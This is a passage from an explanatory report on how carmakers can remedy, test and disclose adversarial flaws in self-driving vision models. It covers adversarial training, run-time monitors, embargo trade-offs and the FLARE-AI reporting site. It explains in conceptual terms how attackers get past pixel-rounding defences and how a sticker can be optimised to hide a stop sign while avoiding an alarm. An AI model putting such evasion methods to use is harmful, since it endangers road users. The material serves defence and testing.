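Lohn and Hoffman also expect responsibility for security to move from vendors to users, because vendors often can't fix the model. This shift works better for an organisation with its own security staff than for a car owner, who can't retrain a model or add a sensor. But owners can stop using a function, so they need to know when it is unsafe.

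### Choosing a remedy

Spring and colleagues note that an operator can act in the surroundings, at the sensor, before the model, after it, or with a separate monitor. The table compares five remedies for a car.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Wrong outputs for the kinds of attack in the new training data | Computing time, full retesting and possibly ordinary accuracy |
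| Input checks | Inputs that look unusual | False alarms, and little protection from an attacker who knows the check |
| Run-time monitor | Dangerous outputs, whatever caused them | An independent source of information and a safe fallback |
| Narrower operating conditions | Danger in the conditions that the carmaker excludes | Some of the function's usefulness |
| Disabling the function | Every hazard the function causes | All of its benefits, including any injuries it prevented |

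**Retraining.** Retraining against adversarial inputs is different from retraining after poisoning, where the aim is to get rid of bad examples. Here the engineers add bad examples on purpose, with correct labels. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after the worst alteration δ from some allowed set Δ:

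minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In practice, a program searches for the alteration that currently fools the model most, trains the model to label the altered picture correctly, and repeats this many times. CERT/CC called this method the only well-tested defence of this kind, but warned that it makes attacks harder without ruling them out. One reason is that the model learns to resist the alterations in the formula's Δ, so if Δ contains only faint noise, the training may do little against a sticker.

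Sources disagree about how much it helps to clean up an image before the model receives it. Cattell and colleagues write that simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat adversarial examples. According to CERT/CC, defences that process the data first don't work when the attacker knows about them. Both can be true, because compression removes fine noise, but an attacker who expects it can design a pattern that survives. A carmaker should assume that attackers will find out about the defence, since anyone can buy the car and experiment with it.

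A run-time monitor might slow the car when its map shows a stop sign that the camera hasn't detected. This works against stickers, fog and leaves, as long as the map is right. It won't help with a temporary sign that isn't on the map, and it needs the same protection from tampering as any other part of the car.

Restricting a car's operating conditions, for example by lowering its speed, can make a flaw much less dangerous. In the stop-sign simulations, one redesigned attack rarely worked at 25 mph. But that result came from only ten runs, and the attack's true success rate could easily be one in three. A carmaker would need many more runs before relying on a speed limit.

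**Disabling a function** is the fastest option if the carmaker can do it remotely, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the flaw. It makes sense as a temporary measure while engineers work on something better, but it may have to be permanent if the hardware can't support a better model. Tesla, for example, told McAfee that it would not fix the older cars that misread the taped speed limit sign.

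Lohn and Hoffman describe a similar decision at OpenAI, which left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A carmaker can leave a nuisance unfixed because of the cost, but not a safety defect.

### Testing a remedy against an attacker who adapts

After a fix, the carmaker should repeat the reported attack, but a failed repeat shows only that one sticker no longer works. According to Spring and colleagues, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its owner had defended it.

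Some defences only make the attack harder to calculate. Suppose a carmaker rounds the brightness of every pixel to one of eight levels. Attackers usually calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Rounding erases most tiny changes, so the calculation gives zero for every pixel and a standard attack program fails. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating which way to change the pixels, then put it back to check the result, and can fool the model about as easily as before.

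The people who test a remedy should therefore know everything about it, and shouldn't be the people who built it. They can attack the model and the remedy together. If an input check raises an alarm about suspicious signs, they search for the sticker s that minimises

D(s) + λA(s)

where D is the model's confidence that it has detected a stop sign and A is the strength of the alarm. A larger λ makes the search put more effort into avoiding the alarm. The testers try several values, because a sticker that beats the model and sets off the alarm has failed, and so has one that avoids the alarm but doesn't hide the sign.

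Testers also need to know that their search for attacks works. A larger sticker should succeed at least as often as a smaller one, and one that covers the whole sign should always hide it from the camera. An attack designed with full knowledge of the car should do at least as well as one copied from another model. If any of these doesn't hold, the testers have probably made a mistake, and they can't conclude that the fix works.

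Fixing one weakness may also create another. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from a classifier but easier to make the classifier detect one that isn't there. After fixing a flaw that lets attackers hide stop signs from a car, testers should also try fake stop signs and check how often the car now stops unnecessarily.

Finally, testers need enough runs to support their claim. If the original attack worked in 20% of runs and the repair did nothing, ten clean runs would still happen about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so claiming a rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. Most of those runs will have to be in a simulator, with enough on a track to check that the simulator is realistic. Even then, the result applies only to the attacks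 that the testers thought of.

### When to publish

Researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish a flaw. Cattell and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI privately about an attack on ChatGPT and published it 90 days later. An online service can protect all its users by updating its own servers, but a carmaker may have to wait for owners to install an update or visit a dealer.

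Suppose the carmaker repairs its cars at a steady rate over ten months, so that 70% of them still have the flaw after 90 days. Before any repairs, each sticker injures 0.2 people on average, as in the earlier example about urgency. Over the whole ten months, the average is 0.1, because on average half the cars on the road are unrepaired.

- If the researcher publishes the sticker on the first day and people put up ten a month, there are 100 stickers and 10 injuries.
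- If the sticker stays secret and other people discover it independently, putting up one every two months, there are five stickers and 0.5 injuries.
- If the secret leaks after three months and nobody has taken precautions, there are about five injuries.

Delaying publication is better here, even with a leak. But these numbers apply only if every unrepaired car keeps using the flawed function. If the carmaker restricts the function on the first day and that prevents 95% of the injuries, immediate publication leads to 0.5 injuries instead of 10. Delay would still be slightly safer, but publication lets outsiders check that the restriction works.

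Secrets are also hard to keep. CISA warns that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the vulnerability themselves, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. If each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five organisations and 64% with 50. Leaks are a particular problem when the flaw is in a widely used algorithm, because it could affect every company that makes driving software.

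As in the braking case, the carmaker can warn owners about the hazard without releasing the attack, which here is the sticker. It can tell them straight away that the car may miss stop signs and that they should stop using the function. CERT/CC cautions that a public notice with no remedy can give attackers an advantage, but these owners do have a remedy, although an inconvenient one. The warning will still encourage some attackers to look for the flaw, so the carmaker should restrict the function first if it can.

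Both sides should agree at the start on when to publish the full details, for example after six months or once 90% of the fleet is repaired, whichever comes first. If the sticker appears on a public road before then, there is little reason left for secrecy. An embargo doesn't suspend the carmaker's legal duty to notify regulators.

Permanent secrecy is harder to justify. CISA advises companies to avoid blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements. Wang and colleagues can't name the car that failed to display stop signs with stickers on them because of their agreement with manufacturers, so its owners don't know about the flaw, though the manufacturer may.

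### Disclosure without an attacker

Most disclosure programmes were designed for vulnerabilities, so a report that a car misses stop signs in fog may not qualify. Cattell and colleagues propose a broader process, coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The model's maker would publish that intent and scope in a document called a model card. Someone reporting a flaw supplies inputs and the outputs the model shouldn't have given. If the maker rejects the report, an independent panel can hear an appeal and look at confidential data that the maker wouldn't show the person who reported the flaw.

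The panel is a useful idea for statistical disputes, where a company says its error rate is normal and a researcher disagrees. Because an old flaw can return after retraining, Cattell and colleagues also want companies to keep accepted examples and test each new version of the model on them, a practice that would suit a carmaker well.

The scope document needs more caution. One sample entry lists certain adversarial examples as a known vulnerability of an image model, which people shouldn't use for sensitive applications. The maker of a general image model can reasonably publish that entry, but a carmaker can't make a missed stop sign acceptable by listing it as a known limitation.

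FLARE-AI is an open-source website, launched in July 2026, meant to accept reports of all kinds of flaws in one place. It turns a reporter's answers into a standard report that computers can read. The reporter can then download it or send it to several organisations at once.

To design the FLARE-AI reporting form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 people. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. FLARE-AI has between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the type of flaw, and only six are compulsory. This is a compromise between reporters, who want a short form, and companies, which want enough detail to act.

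One of its connections is to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's staff review reports with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team, and they can then contact the affected companies and issue CVE numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* traces that team to a decision in summer 2023, so the team has had some time to gain experience.

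There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. The university's announcement doesn't include the number of reports received or an example of a flaw fixed as a result. During the design, security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found earlier. This tested whether people can fill it in, but not whether it speeds up repairs.

It also isn't aimed at cars, and none of the 49 people came from a carmaker. AI developers wanted to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and in which country, which is sensible for a chatbot. Someone who reports a vehicle flaw should add the speed, the lighting, the distance and what the car did.

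### Carmakers and Auto-ISAC

A researcher who finds a flaw in a car should normally start with its manufacturer. Several carmakers have run public reporting programmes for years, including Tesla, which began paying for reports through the company Bugcrowd in 2015, and General Motors, which opened its programme in 2016. The researcher should check whether the programme covers attacks on the car's surroundings, such as altered road signs, because a policy written for computer break-ins may not mention them. If it doesn't, the report should begin by describing the unsafe driving that the flaw causes, so that whoever reads it sends it to the safety team.

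Carmakers also formed Auto-ISAC, the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center, in 2015 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Such a body could solve part of the coordination problem that Spring and colleagues describe. Several carmakers may buy the same camera system, and an outside researcher can't easily find out which ones. Auto-ISAC could send its members the test from a report, and each could try it on its own cars without revealing which model it uses. Spring and colleagues cite medical devices as a precedent, because regulation and the health sector's sharing centre helped manufacturers learn to handle vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works for machine learning in cars, because members share much of the information in private.

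If the manufacturer doesn't answer, or the flaw seems to affect several companies, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to coordinate. If people could be hurt before any of them responds, the researcher should also tell the safety regulator, such as NHTSA.
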